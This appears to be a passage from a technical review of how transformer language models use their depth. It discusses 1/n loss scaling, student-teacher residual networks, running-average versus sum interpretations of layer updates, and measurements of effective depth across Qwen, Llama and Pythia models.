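Liu and colleagues also trained small residual student networks without attention to imitate a 128-layer teacher. The students had 6 to 48 layers and the same width as the teacher, so only depth limited how well they could imitate it. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its hidden state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, and the hidden state moved more like a random walk. A student with fewer layers cannot reproduce every step of such a walk, so its layers have to approximate the total change.

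With the random-walk teacher, the students' loss fell roughly as 1/n. The middle layers of the trained networks also resembled those of a language model, with evenly sized steps that were smaller in deeper networks and neighbouring updates almost at right angles. With the smooth teacher, the exponent rose towards 3 as training converged. Adding a second MLP to each block let the block first estimate the state halfway through the step. This raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher but left it near 1 for the random-walk teacher, because a more accurate stepping method helps only if the path is smooth.

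The smooth teacher also produced an exponent near 1 when its output distributions were sharply peaked, with most of the probability on a few options. Liu and colleagues attribute this to slow training, since these students' loss was still falling at the end. They argue that smooth dynamics are unlikely in language models because such dynamics should give an exponent of 3 once training has converged. However, Liu and Gore attribute the slow fall of language models' loss during training to the peaked distributions that these models learn. Real models may therefore resemble the slow students, in which case an exponent near 1 would not rule out a smooth path. The angles between neighbouring updates are not a clear test either, because these updates were far from parallel even in students of the smooth teacher.

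### A smooth path with noisy steps

Averaging and smooth dynamics can also occur together. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studied residual networks that start from random weights and train for a fixed number of steps. As the number of layers n grows, with suitably scaled updates, the network approaches a continuous path. This happens even if each layer has only a few units, because the units in neighbouring layers act as random samples of the same rate of change. For blocks with two-layer MLPs, the distance between the network's output and that of the limit is at most of order

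1/n + √(D/(nM))

where D is now the width of the stream and M the number of hidden units in each block. The first term is the error of Euler's method, and the second is a sampling error that shrinks through averaging.

In transformers, M is usually proportional to D, which leaves a sampling error of about 1/√n. If the limiting network is close to the best possible one, this error adds to the loss in proportion to its square, so the loss falls as 1/n. Liu and colleagues attribute the same law to ensemble averaging. Neighbouring updates could also look unrelated if the noise in each is large compared with their shared direction. Chizat did not prove this for trained language models, but the result shows that a 1/n law and nearly perpendicular updates do not rule out a smooth path.

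### A running average or a sum?

The averaging that Liu and colleagues describe is closer to the ensemble view than to the iterative estimation of Greff and colleagues, who require every intermediate value to be an unbiased estimate of the final one. A running average meets this requirement, but a sum of equal contributions does not. Suppose the true value is 10 and four layers produce the estimates 12, 8, 11 and 9. A network that keeps the average of the estimates so far holds 12, 10, 10.33 and 10 after successive layers. A network that starts at zero and adds a quarter of each estimate also ends at 10, but its earlier values of 3, 5 and 7.75 are all too low.

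| After layer | New estimate | Running average | Sum of quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 10.33 | 7.75 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Both networks end at 10. The running average is unbiased after every layer, and its updates shrink because each new estimate gets less weight than the last. The sum's updates stay about the same size, and the sum is unbiased only after the last layer.

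The measured updates do not shrink as a running average requires. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers turn the stream by similar angles and change its length little, so their updates must also be roughly equal in length. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the updates get smaller relative to the stream, but mainly because the stream grows faster than they do. The pattern is closer to a sum, though not a pure one, because the layers in Pythia 410M must also remove old content. If each update were at right angles to the stream and turned it by 26 degrees, the stream would lengthen by 11% per layer, or about tenfold over 22 layers, but its length stays about the same.

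Because of normalisation, a network that adds equal contributions can behave like one that keeps a running average. After k of n layers, the sum is exactly k/n times the running average, so the two vectors differ only in length. Every sublayer and the final readout normalise the stream before using it, which removes that difference. Greff and colleagues' condition could therefore fail for the raw stream and still hold for its direction. The bias of the logit lens in GPT-Neo counts against this weaker version too, because the lens normalises the stream before reading it.

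### Averaging within groups of layers

Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker form of composition. Layers may form *functional groups*, where layers in the same group do the same job and different groups do different jobs. As the model gets deeper, the number of jobs stays the same and each group has more layers to average over.

The 1/n law cannot rule this out. Suppose that a fraction p of the layers does one job and the rest do another that depends on it. If each group averages its own errors, the depth term is roughly

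c_1/(pn) + c_2/((1 - p)n)

which is still proportional to 1/n. The same holds for any fixed number of groups. Functional groups also fit the linear maps between the two Qwen models, since a job that takes up the middle third of a shallow model would take up the middle third of a deep one. They leave room for induction heads and two-hop answers, which need one result before the next, and they resemble the textbook passage that Greff and colleagues quote about a chain of computations deeper than its graph of concepts.

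Liu and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The space needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of "space needle", which made the model fail, and then restored the original stream at one layer and one position at a time. Restoring any of the landmark's tokens largely recovered the answer in an earlier group of layers, as did restoring the last token of "downtown" in a later group. This suggests that the model first retrieves facts about the landmark and then selects the city.

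The restoration experiment is much weaker evidence for averaging within each group. Restoring the stream at a layer also restores everything that earlier layers wrote there, so restoration can work equally well at many layers even if only one of them retrieved the fact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the uneven recovery from layer to layer, which they interpret as noisy, redundant computation. But the experiment used one prompt and one draw of noise, and five smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" too little probability to test. Removing certain single layers also ruins mathematical performance in Qwen and Llama, which is hard to explain if every group consists of interchangeable estimators.

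### Effective depth and difficulty

A model's *effective depth* is the number of layers it uses for substantial computation, as opposed to small adjustments. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) measures it in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures is the layer at which the average cosine between updates and the stream turns from negative to positive. The table gives this depth as a fraction of all layers for the instruction-tuned models, with tasks ordered from easiest (everyday situations) to hardest (high-school mathematics contests).

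| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The fraction does not rise steadily with model size, and it is never highest for the contest problems. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer also did not show greater effective depth. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models reason better because they use more text, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

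Their measures disagree about what fraction of the network is effective. For the 32B model on HellaSwag, the cosine measure gives 0.69, while two measures based on the logit lens give 0.95 and 0.97. One of the lens measures also put the effective depth of a 28-layer reasoning model at layer 1 on GSM8K, but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. Fractions from different measures therefore can't be compared, and the lack of a trend is more credible than any single value.

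*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found some dependence on difficulty with a more controlled task. The model reads a short story describing a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and has to name the relation between two people in a single token, so it cannot write out intermediate steps and the results are not averaged over a long answer. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The paper suggests that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

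The effect was clearer when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, with correct answers to longer chains emerging later in the network. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training, perhaps because they had no layers left for the extra steps. When the researchers allowed only small changes to attention, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer chains, but the lens showed little dependence on difficulty. Csordás and colleagues also saw later steps use deeper layers in small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, but fine-tuning a Llama model on arithmetic had only a marginal effect. Transformers can evidently learn to use more layers for longer computations, but ordinary language training seems to produce this behavior only weakly.

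In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) report a larger effect in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many turns. Skipping a layer affected more layers, and deeper ones, in later turns than in the first. They attribute this to the growing complexity of the task. But they measured the largest effect at any position, and later turns contain more text and so more positions. If 1% of positions show a large effect, there is a 63% chance of finding at least one among 100 positions, and finding one among 1,000 is almost certain. Some or all of the increase could therefore come from length alone. Testing a long but easy conversation would help separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

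*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) also reports that harder tasks generally need more active layers. It counts a layer as idle when the streams before and after it are very similar, a test that can miss a small but important update. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found similarly uneven use of depth in protein sequence models, where a subset of layers does most of the useful computation and the others mainly make small refinements.
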